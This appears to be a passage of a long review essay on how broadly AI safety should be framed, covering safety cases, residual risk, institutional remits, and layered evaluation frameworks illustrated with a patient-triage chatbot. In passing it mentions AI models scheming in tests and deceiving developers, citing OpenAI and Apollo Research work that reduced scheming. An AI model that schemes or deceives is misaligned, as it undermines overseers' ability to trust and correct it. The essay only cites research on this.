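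Traditional safety cases have problems too. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely justifies a decision the company had already made. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Their example sets out an argument about deception by a model and about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with controls before, during and after release. It shows what a developer would have to prove, but it has placeholders such as "X%" where the results should go, so it doesn't establish whether anyone can prove it.

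The traditional method's treatment of *residual risk*, the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, would improve almost any AI safety plan. In Britain, companies have to reduce risks until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A named *risk owner* then decides whether to accept what is left or spend more. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. Someone would still have to decide whether the remaining fraction was acceptable, and for which uses.

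If the chatbot met all four requirements, about 21 of every 100 urgent patients would still not get care in time. A safety case would have to state that number, explain why the health service can't reasonably reduce it, and name the person who accepts it. The medical director might well refuse to sign, for example if the nurse telephone line that the chatbot replaced used to get 85 of every 100 urgent patients to hospital.

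## Does a wider frame draw attention away from specific hazards?

The dilution argument, a reconstruction of what critics fear, is that a team told to consider the whole system will have too little staff time left to measure the risk from the errors most likely to kill someone. A medical director can decide whether to accept the remaining risk only if somebody has measured it.

### What dilution would cost

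Suppose the chatbot team has 600 hours for testing before release. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than 2 percent of strokes, the team needs about 150 test cases without a miss. If each case takes two hours to write and check with a doctor, testing for strokes takes 300 hours, so the team has time to test only strokes and heart attacks to that standard. If it instead divides its time equally among twelve topics, including hospital finance and staff morale, it can test only 25 stroke cases. Even if the chatbot caught all 25, the team could rule out only miss rates above about 11 percent with the same confidence.

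Money and political attention are limited. A minister willing to fund two new safety measures gets little help from a list of forty, and a wide frame doesn't rank them. *Unsafe at any AUC* has an "intentionally broad" definition of an AI system, which includes cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces" along with data, models and screens. Its stopping rule is to include as much as is necessary to assess how the system could lead to a defined loss. That rule excludes irrelevant matters, but political and economic forces are relevant to nearly every loss, so the minister still doesn't know which two measures to fund.

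The critics also worry that if a developer, a hospital, an insurer and a regulator all contributed to a patient's death, each can blame the other three.

How much a team loses by spreading its time depends on what it would otherwise have achieved in those hours. If the chatbot team has already spent 1,000 hours on strokes, it will probably find little in another 50, but by watching patients for 50 hours it might learn that 30 in 100 leave out the decisive symptom. The dilution argument is weakest in cases like this, where the team has already found most of what a test can find. It is strongest when a test has to reach a certain size before it is useful.

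Knowledge of society can also help a team find a specific fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used the money spent on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they were explicitly concerned about bias. Someone who knew how unequal access to care was could have told them what to check, and they could then have fixed the model by changing it to predict illness instead of spending.

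### Reason's doubts about remote causes

Researchers on industrial accidents had a similar argument decades ago. One of the doubters was James Reason, a British psychologist who had done a great deal to widen the search for causes. He is known for the Swiss cheese model, in which a system's defences are slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by pilots or operators. Others are "latent conditions" such as poor training or maintenance, which may go back to a manager's decision years earlier. Reason compared these conditions to germs already in the body, and advised organisations to look for them before an accident.

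*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first criticism of Reason's Swiss cheese model to his own 1997 book, where he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place from the accident. In an essay on the same worry, he proposed judging every kind of cause, from the individual up to society, by whether considering it helps people understand, predict and, most importantly, prevent accidents.

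Reason (2015), in *Error Management in Aviation*, a set of lecture slides that a blog reposted under his name, lists five concerns about remote factors:

1. They have little causal specificity.
2. They are outside the control of the people who manage the system, and mostly intractable.
3. Many systems share their effects.
4. The more exhaustive an inquiry is, the more likely it is to find them.
5. They are present in normal times as well as before accidents, and only closer factors distinguish the two.

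The fourth concern is a warning about evidence. If every long inquiry traces the accident back to the finance ministry, budget cuts will appear in many accident reports partly because the inquiries were long. The fifth would be decisive if it were always true, but the American research on chemical sites found that accidents were more common where the parent company had more debt. Debt is far removed from a leaking valve, but it helped to distinguish sites that had accidents from sites that didn't.

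The second and third concerns depend on who is asking. A legislator can change national budgets, but an airline's safety manager can't. A factor that affects every airline does little to explain why one aircraft crashed, yet it may be the best thing to change, since a single reform would protect passengers everywhere. In the patient chatbot example, fear of the bill keeps some patients at home whichever hospital they live near. Each hospital could phone its own patients who stay away, or one change in the insurance rules could help patients at every hospital.

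Reason accepts that the wider search brought great benefits in understanding accidents. His doubt is about prevention, where he suspects diminishing returns, and he suggests looking at individuals again. One tool he recommends is the Poisson distribution, which shows how often people would have repeated accidents by chance alone if all of them faced the same danger. With an average of λ incidents per pilot, the share of pilots who have exactly *k* is

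*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots who average 0.5 incidents a year. Chance alone would give about 14 of them three or more. If the airline finds 40, something other than chance is involved. For pilots whose incidents happen under particular conditions, Reason suggests retraining. For those whose incidents cluster in time, which may point to trouble at home, he suggests perhaps counselling. This advice is specific, and the airline can follow it without reforming anything else. But the calculation assumes that all the pilots face equal danger. The 40 might fly to the most dangerous airports, so the airline would need to check their routes before retraining anyone.

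Young and colleagues shared the worry about investigators. In a 2004 paper, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, they feared that inquiries based on the model could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when an ordinary human error was the main cause. Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model, partly because it helped to move accident prevention beyond the individual operator.

### Where institutions drew the line

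The British government has narrowed a remit of this kind. When it launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised national security and crime, and the government gave the institute a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute would focus on. It would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

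The institute's scope still included dangers that don't involve a criminal. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

Critics objected to different parts of the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, and thought it unclear whether the government had another plan for them. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focuses on the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argues that advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them in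 defence could threaten national security.

According to The Independent, Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". If he was right, dropping bias from the remit freed hardly any staff, so the old remit can't have drawn much of their attention away from other hazards. If the work did change, Birtwistle had good reason to ask who would take over what the institute gave up.

The AI Security Institute, which was part of the Cabinet Office by June 2026, now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording neither restores bias to the institute's list of risks nor rules it out. The institute has studied some hazards in depth, as its attacks on the simulated Zero Energy network showed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it could have done so with bias still on the list.

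The European Union made a similar choice in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The final version, published in July 2025, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they may still identify discrimination as one, but they don't have to presume that it is.

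*ASTRA*, a framework from India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), defines an AI safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design. Its rule of thumb is that a risk counts if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Caste bias counts because better training data might help. Malicious deepfakes also count, because the paper attributes them to missing safeguards. It sets aside the loss of mental skills, labour market disruption and digital addiction as "ill-defined", systemic problems that technical work alone can't solve.

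The rule is easy to apply to the patient chatbot. A patient's failure to mention chest pain is a safety risk because a new version could ask about it, but her fear of the hospital bill is not, because no new version can lower the bill. But the rule doesn't always give the results that Aggarwal and colleagues want. They exclude digital addiction, yet a chatbot that stopped urging people to keep talking might well be less addictive. They also exclude the deliberate use of autonomous weapons because such weapons work as designed, although a more constrained version could presumably do less harm. They want to count lost opportunities as risks, such as a farming tool that fails smallholders with poor internet connections, but whether the rule includes this case depends on whether a version that works offline would solve the problem or the village needs a phone mast.

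Aggarwal and colleagues think the risks their framework leaves out include some of the most existential threats from AI. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but say that nobody can usually estimate the likelihood of an AI failure, which leaves severity as the main guide. A ranking by severity would put some of the excluded risks near the top. The framework excludes them because its intended users, such as system designers and auditors, have no obvious way to fix them, not because they matter less. That is a reasonable way to divide up work, provided somebody else takes on the rest. The first version is narrower still and covers only education and lending.

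The Indian framework keeps bias in its remit, while the British institute dropped it and the European code made it optional. Bias is a social harm, but a tester can examine it as precisely as a software flaw. For example, she could send a lending model 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in a surname associated with caste, and count how often the answers differ. An institution can therefore include social harms in a narrow remit, or cover a wide remit using only technical tests. Aggarwal and colleagues give vagueness as a reason for leaving something out, but the British government gave security as its reason for dropping bias. Neither the government nor Kyle's critics produced evidence that work on bias had delayed work on weapons.

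### The same complaint about existential risk

Supporters of the sociotechnical view also accuse people who worry that AI could destroy humanity of drawing attention away from specific hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when this distracts from how parts interact in "specific, real-world complex systems". By this argument, worrying about a runaway superintelligence distracts from hazards such as the hospital program that underrates Black patients.

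*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how this quarrel became public. In March 2023 an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. Researchers who study present harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones. They feared that work on existential risk was taking money, talent and regulators' time away from discrimination and the treatment of workers. People on the other side dispute that this imbalance exists, and some of them compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

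Bristow and colleagues consider the two camps caricatures, since many people hold views from both and the two sides support many of the same policies. They also report that people disagree about how far the resources are zero-sum, meaning one side can gain only what the other loses. If a law makes companies report serious incidents, for instance, one inspector may learn about both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but that inspector can't test a lending model and a biology model at the same time.

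Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in three online experiments with members of the public in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, puts the number of participants at over 10,000. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines did not make people less worried about present harms, as they should have if the complaint were right about public opinion. People remained more concerned about the present harms than about the catastrophe.

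*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that people should normally assume such claims of distraction are false. The post also points out that Hoes had called the existential worries "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so any bias on her part probably ran against the finding. Hoes is more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

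The caution is justified because a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, whereas a funder dividing £10 million between the two can spend more on one only by spending less on the other. If this funder moved £2 million from bias to existential risk after a year of alarming headlines, its staff could still truthfully say in a survey that they care about bias as much as ever. But if the same headlines also persuaded the government to double the fund, and bias research received 40 percent of £20 million instead of 60 percent of £10 million, its funding would rise by £2 million even though its share fell by a third.

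Headlines in an experiment also differ from years of campaigning, and the participants weren't the officials who write remits. The experiments do count against one way crowding out might happen, which is that frightening stories make the public stop caring about anything smaller. They don't test whether a sociotechnical frame makes engineers neglect strokes. Testing that would require records of staff hours and grants from before and after a body's remit changed, and the same records from a similar body whose remit didn't change. The British institute's records from 2024 to 2026 would be a good place to start.

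### What belongs in the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad scope for the field on principle. They propose the Safety Conception, by which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many researchers to agree with this definition when they see it, but find that researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or the concentration of power as marginal. The definition conflicts with the habits of describing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems and thinking of the field as a branch of safety engineering.

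Harding and Kirk-Giannini use *conceptual engineering*, which means asking what concept it would be best to have, regardless of which one people use now. They think the choice matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments invite as experts. Their definition of AI safety includes research on both surveillance and AI-assisted terrorism. They want researchers in these two areas to work together more closely, and both to have a voice in political discussions of AI safety. They think funders should then compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits, without "arbitrary distinctions" between them, which they expect would prevent more harm.

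The Safety Conception is broad in a different way from the sociotechnical view. By its definition, a researcher who removes weapons material from training data and never studies users is doing AI safety, and so is someone who tests a model for bias in a laboratory. A person can accept the Safety Conception and still think that model-level analysis is usually enough, or reject it and study only catastrophes, paying close attention to the organisations that might cause them.

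Comparing projects on their merits is hard. One project might be likely to prevent 1,000 unfair loan refusals, while another has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a million deaths, or ten deaths prevented in expectation. Choosing between them requires estimating a probability that nobody can measure well and judging how much an unfair refusal matters compared with a death. Narrowing the field doesn't avoid this comparison, as a critic might claim, because a funder who excludes bias by definition has in effect given it a value of zero without having to defend that number.

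The critics' case is stronger for individual organisations. People who are good at finding software flaws may have no talent for detecting discrimination in lending, and an institute will probably do better work if it specialises than if it hires one expert of each kind. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about what the field should include, and a wide field can contain specialised institutes, just as medicine contains eye hospitals. This arrangement fails if every institute specialises in the same few hazards, so Birtwistle was right to ask about a plan for the others.

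### Who answers when everyone is responsible

Defenders of the wider frame argue that it holds more people responsible without excusing developers. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts how Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars treated safety as a set of interlocking responsibilities across society, which made manufacturers answerable along with drivers. The article also argues that much of the narrower, model-focused work itself ends up excusing executives by "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers or to consumers.

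More responsible parties are safer only if each of them stays reasonably alert. Suppose a developer working alone would notice a dangerous fault 80 percent of the time. If five parties share the job and each notices it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^5.

With *q* at 30 percent, the five together catch the fault 83 percent of the time, slightly more often than the developer alone. At 20 percent, they catch it only 67 percent of the time. The group matches the lone developer when *q* is about 27.5 percent, so each party can be far less careful than that developer before the group does worse. But the parties are seldom independent. If the hospital, the insurer and the regulator all rely on the developer's test report, a mistake in the report could mislead all of them, and the four extra parties would add very little.

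In the experiments with teams of AI agents, naming one safety lead helped on the sepsis task, but making everyone responsible did not, which gives the critics some support. People may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to be wary of a policy that makes everyone responsible without naming a safety lead.

Sharing the cost of harm can weaken incentives even when everyone is alert to the hazard. If the chatbot's failure to ask about chest pain will cause £1 million of harm, and the developer can prevent it for £400,000, a developer who has to pay for all the harm will fix the fault. If a court splits the bill equally among the developer, the hospital, the insurer and the regulator, the developer owes £250,000 and saves money by doing nothing. Legal scholars propose charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That is the developer for the missing question, and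 probably the hospital for a patient who never arrives, because it can phone her. Someone has to look at the whole system to identify the right party, but each hazard can then be assigned to one party.

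## How do layered frameworks combine tests of the model with study of the system?

Anyone accountable for a hazard needs to know what evidence to collect and what to do if, for example, a medical model does well in tests but patients are harmed anyway. Layered frameworks sort this evidence by level, but several only list the levels. The more useful ones also specify how a result at one level should change what people do at the next.

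### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes three layers for evaluating AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Its main example is misinformation.

*Capability evaluation* covers the AI system alone, including its training data and filters. An evaluator might measure how often the system's answers are false. *Human interaction evaluation* covers people using the system. Whether they believe a false answer may depend on who they are and whether the app labels generated content. *Systemic impact evaluation* covers the institutions, economy and environment around the system. False answers may do less damage to public knowledge in a country with trusted fact-checkers than in one without.

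Some harms appear only at the systemic layer. One student who writes an essay with a model's help affects nobody else, but if millions of people write with the same few models, their ideas may become more alike.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters tested text output, four evaluations tested audio and none tested video. Coverage was limited even for well-studied hazards. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and about one in six covered links between gender and occupation. The evaluations did not cover traits such as age, religion or disability.

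The list depended on what one group of AI researchers knew about. It may have missed work by psychologists and economists, who are more likely to study people and institutions, so there was perhaps more work on the upper layers than the list shows.

Weidinger and colleagues say little about how the layers connect. They stress that the layers are not "sequential or dependent on each other" and that people can work on all of them at once. They give the main responsibility for the capability layer to the model's developer, for human interaction to the company that builds the application, and for systemic impact to governments and other outsiders. They also want organisations to be able to delay a release, or suspend a system already in use, when someone detects a risk. But they don't specify which results should lead to a delay or suspension, or what to do when results from different layers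 conflict. They leave it to bodies such as expert groups and democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also point out that false statements may matter more in a news app than in a tool for creative work.

Nobody seems to have repeated their count on the same scale. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between human annotators, sets out the same three layers. The studies of patients and voters who talked with chatbots have since added to the human interaction layer. However, *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, still calls field testing of AI "relatively nascent".

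### Sixteen benchmarks and 180 transcripts

A newer but narrower count comes from the University of Oxford. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of evidence about alignment:

- **Model level:** what training did to the model's weights and behaviour.
- **Response level:** how good the model's answers are when the input is fixed.
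- **Interaction level:** how the model behaves over a conversation, such as whether it asks about an unclear request.
- **Deployment level:** how the whole system behaves inside an organisation, with its policies and oversight.

Testing a chatbot on written cases, which is ordinarily a form of model-level analysis, belongs to the response level in this scheme.

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a system in use as

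*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

Here *M* is the model's weights, *C* is the context (the users, the task and the oversight), and *S* is the *scaffolding*, which is what a developer adds around the model, such as instructions, memory, search tools and screens. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of *M* alone gives both hospitals the same score, although the second is more likely to discover that a patient is allergic to the drug.

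The logic is sound, but the equation doesn't show how much *B* changes with *S* and *C*, or whether that change affects how models rank.

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks to find out what existing tests cover. Two outside coders scored each benchmark on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). All 16 scored 0 on *verification support*, which means helping the user check an answer, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. Fifteen scored 0 on *steerability*, the user's control over how the model reaches its answer, and the other scored 1. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

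Using real conversations did not guarantee better coverage. WildBench draws on more than a million chat logs, but it scores single responses against a checklist. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, but it covers only one of the four dimensions on which Chatbot Arena scored above 0. The four benchmarks designed to test interaction mostly measure different things. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers facts about a user that matter for safety, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification when it should.

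The audit covers only benchmarks, so it leaves out studies like the one by Bean and colleagues. Vishwarupe and colleagues also chose the benchmarks and the dimensions. One of the 16 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, tests knowledge and reasoning, so its score of 0 for helping users is no surprise. Still, a developer who reports only these 16 scores has published no evidence on whether users can catch the model's mistakes.

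Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether scaffolding could make models more helpful in this respect. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each produced 60 transcripts, using four scaffolds: a plain chatbot, one that asked clarifying questions first, one that proposed a plan and waited for approval, and one that prompted the model to help the user check its answer. The coders did not know which scaffold each transcript came from.

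The checking scaffold raised Claude's average score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o's average was 0.33 with every scaffold. Llama's score changed little and was highest with the plain chatbot.

A hospital that compared Claude at 0.42 with GPT-4o at 0.33 would have little reason to prefer either. With the checking scaffold, one model does everything the coders were looking for and the other does hardly any of it, so the hospital would need to test each model together with the scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that nobody can close the gap at the model level. Their result supports this only in part, because the scaffold worked with only one of the two models.

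The experiment was small, with averages that seem to come from about a dozen transcripts each, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say only that they detected no effect on GPT-4o "at this sample size". GPT-4o, from 2024, is the oldest of the three models, so newer models may simply follow such instructions better. The coders also judged what the model offered, so the results don't show that a user would catch more mistakes.

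Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to replace a single alignment score with a profile that reports the evidence from each level, how the results change with the scaffolding, and which products the evidence supports. This connects the levels by limiting what a company may claim, since good answers to fixed prompts would no longer be enough to call a product aligned. The company would still have to decide whether a score of 0.33 should delay the launch.

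### NIST's pilot

NIST's research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests the same applications at three levels: *model testing*, *red teaming* and *field testing*. Model testing checks an application's claimed abilities with prepared prompts, while in field testing people use the application as they normally would. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), evaluators follow the same tasks through all three levels. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

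The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. Discussing a television series without spoilers represented protecting private or dangerous information. A travel planner represented systems that confidently state falsehoods, and a meal planner represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias.

The materials published by NIST (2025) describe the tests at each level. In model testing, the meal planner received fixed prompts, including a request for Independence Day hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make it suggest forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences, then answered a questionnaire. Annotators read the conversations and judged whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times.

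*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines this evidence in a *measurement tree*. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each point higher up summarises those below it, so a reader can trace a bad score back to the questions that caused it. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. The table shows scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The tasks differ, so the columns are not comparable with one another.

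| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did badly in model testing but fairly well in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the model may handle scripted prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If users overlook dangerous ingredients, nobody should release the planner, but if the prompts were unrealistic, NIST should rewrite them.

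NIST's detailed scores suggest that users' mistakes are not the main explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions about conversations from both kinds of test. Their scores averaged 6.30 for model testing and 2.84 for field testing, where lower is better, so the annotators also judged that the field conversations went better. This doesn't show that the planner is safe, because the pilot had only 19 field testers and probably none of them had coeliac disease, which affects about one person in 100.

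The television guide did worse in the field, largely because users found its answers unhelpful and incomplete. The typical user strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers, but this good result had no effect on the total because the tree uses the median of the scores for users' questions. A manager who saw only the score of 4.29 might tighten the spoiler filter, even though the guide may already have been withholding too much.

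Taking the highest score connects the levels in one definite way, because a good result in the field can't cancel a bad one in model testing. Greenberg and colleagues also define a stricter comparison, in which one system counts as no riskier than another only if it scores no higher at every point in the tree. Suppose one meal planner scores 6 in model testing and 3 in the field, and another scores 3 and 6. Both have an overall score of at least 6, but neither counts as safer by the stricter comparison. A buyer would then have to find out why each planner's scores differ between levels.

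No decision depends on these scores. NIST's Reva Schwartz told AFCEA, an association for defence and government technology professionals, that the programme is not for oversight or certification. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later rounds will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they will tolerate. The programme's web page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists documents only from the pilot.

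### Deciding where to act

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University assigns both evidence and interventions to levels. It recommends starting from a harm, mapping the parts of the system that contribute to it, and only then choosing where to act. O'Keefe likewise thinks interventions belong at several levels, but the essay also considers who is best placed to carry out each one. It compares candidates by their independence, expertise and ability to do the work, and by how well they represent the people affected.

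The essay applies this to sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Companies that compile training data can remove such images once, so that developers who use the data don't each have to. StopNCII, an organisation that works with victims, can help these companies identify the images. Model developers can test and filter what their models produce, and payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove the images when a victim notifies them.

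The example assigns each action an owner, which the sociotechnical view often fails to do. But the essay doesn't explain how one owner's results should affect another's work. If an audit found that a popular model still produced such images, the data companies might need to filter again, or the developer might need to withdraw the model. The essay's main criticism is that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm, yet it gives no measure of whether the whole set of actions has worked here.

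Basir (2025), an engineer at the University of Waterloo, comes closer to a rule in *The Social Responsibility Stack*. The framework has six layers:

1. the values that the system should respect, which engineers turn into measurable limits;
2. a model of the system's effects on people and institutions;
3. safeguards in the design;
4. screens that help users question the system;
5. continuous auditing;
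6. a governing board, with advice from the people affected.

Like STPA, the framework treats safety as a problem of control. Auditors track several signals, and a signal that crosses its threshold triggers a response. One signal is the share of decisions in which a person had a real chance to intervene:

*A* = 1 − *N*(auto) / *N*(total)

*N*(auto) counts the decisions the system made without meaningful human review or a chance to object. Suppose nurses review 300 of the patient chatbot's 1,000 daily consultations, and patients cannot challenge the rest. Then *A* is 0.3. If the board has set a minimum of 0.4, the health service must arrange 100 more reviews a day. Other possible responses are to restrict a function or restore an earlier version of the system. Basir favours the smallest response that brings the signals back within their limits. The upper layers also affect the lower ones, since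 engineers have to redesign the safeguards when the board changes a limit.

Basir supplies neither the thresholds nor data from a working system, and presents some of the mathematics as illustrative. The choice of signal can also hide a problem. One fairness signal measures how far the system's predictions for a group have moved from a baseline. If a chatbot missed twice as many heart attacks in women as in men on its first day and still does, its predictions have not moved, so the signal stays at zero. Restoring the earlier version would not help, because it had the same fault. Basir also proposes a limit on the difference between groups' error rates, which would catch the fault if the board set it low enough.

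In *The Missing Variable*, three engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology propose a single number for the social side of risk. A standard risk assessment lists possible accidents, with the likelihood and consequences of each. The engineers adjust it by a score from 0 to 2 for "socio-technical alignment". A score below 1 means the technology, its operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk, and a score above 1 means a poor fit increases it. If the score simply multiplied the risk, 10 expected injuries a year would become 8 with a score of 0.8 and 13 with a score of 1.3.

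One example is an AI system that warns staff when hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration while a ship is refuelling. Engineers add one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data. The standard calculation will typically show a lower risk, but staff who aren't trained to understand the new alerts may respond worse than before.

This is a useful warning, but the score isn't ready for use. It depends on separate scores for the technology, the operators and the organisation, and the engineers give no formula for combining them. They acknowledge that their example, which contains no measurements, does not validate the idea. The upper limit of 2 also seems too low. If operators who used to act on 95 of every 100 warnings now act on 50, the number of ignored warnings rises tenfold. An analyst could record that directly as a higher likelihood of an accident, without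 a new variable. The score lets a weakness in training raise the estimated risk of the technology, but no score requires anyone to stop using the system.

### A release rule for the chatbot

A health service could combine the three layers with thresholds like Basir's. The rule below illustrates this for the patient chatbot, using invented figures.

| Evidence | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
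| **Model:** 1,000 written urgent cases that include the decisive symptom | More than 20 missed | No release |
| **Model:** 1,000 opening messages, sent to the old and new versions | Different advice or a different next question for more than 50 | New user study before release |
| **Users:** 200 volunteers act out urgent cases | Chatbot sends fewer than 170 to hospital | No release until the developer fixes the cause |
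| **Field:** patients who die or need emergency admission within three days of advice to wait | 7 to 9 in a month | Nurses review all further advice to wait while the team investigates |
| **Field:** the same count | 10 or more in a month | Withdrawal that day |

A model that misses more than 20 written cases is not released, even if the volunteers do well with it. Some dangerous conditions are too rare for 200 volunteers to cover, but a tester can write as many cases as she needs. A health service that took the worst score, as NIST does, would treat the meal planner the same way.

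The chatbot always needs a user study before its first release, but an update needs another only if it changes how the chatbot talks to patients. Suppose a new version misses 12 of the written cases, down from 18, but asks a different next question in 140 of the 1,000 conversations. The model has improved, but the update still needs a new user study because patients may answer the new questions less fully than those in the old study.

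If the new version then sends only 160 of the 200 volunteers to hospital, the team should look at the other 40 conversations. If volunteers never mentioned the decisive symptom, the designer should change the questions. If they mentioned it and the chatbot misjudged it, the developer should add those conversations to the written cases, so that the next test of the model includes them. The study is large enough to be useful, because a version that would send 88 percent of volunteers to hospital has only about an 8 percent chance of failing through bad luck, and one that would send 80 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing.

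The field thresholds need a baseline rate, because some patients become seriously ill soon after receiving sound advice to wait. Suppose the nurse telephone line's records show 4 such patients a month among a similar number of callers. If the chatbot is as safe as the nurses, a Poisson distribution predicts that 10 or more cases will occur in a single month, triggering withdrawal, about once in ten years. If the chatbot triples the average to 12, the chance of withdrawal is 76 percent in the first month and 94 percent within two.

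A smaller increase is harder to detect. If the chatbot doubles the average to 8, the count reaches 10 in only 28 percent of months. The fault would then last three or four months on average, and about 14 more patients than usual would die or need emergency admission. This is why there is a lower threshold of 7, which the count would reach in 69 percent of months. Nurses would probably start checking the chatbot's advice much sooner, but the lower threshold would also cause a false alarm about every nine months.

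Withdrawing the chatbot also depends on having something to replace it. If the health service closed its telephone line when it bought the chatbot, the medical director may hesitate to switch the chatbot off even after the count reaches 10. Following the rule therefore includes paying to keep some of the nurses available.

### Evidence that is expensive and late

A finance director might keep the written cases and cut the volunteers. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a similar argument, that only tests of the model can run on a large scale and allow fair comparisons between laboratories. They reply that such tests are easy to compare but often don't measure what matters to users. They propose that every laboratory use the same fixed set of scaffolds, so that results could be compared at the interaction level too. Their 180 transcripts suggest that this could be fairly cheap, but it wouldn't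 replace a study of real users.

Studies of users are still expensive and slow. Greenberg and colleagues concede that their method may require substantial spending on people and specialist equipment before it produces any results. Bean and colleagues' results appeared only after stronger models had replaced the ones they tested. A company that updates its chatbot every month can't wait a year to learn whether each version is safe. The rule requires a new study only when the conversation changes, but a company that keeps changing it would still need many.

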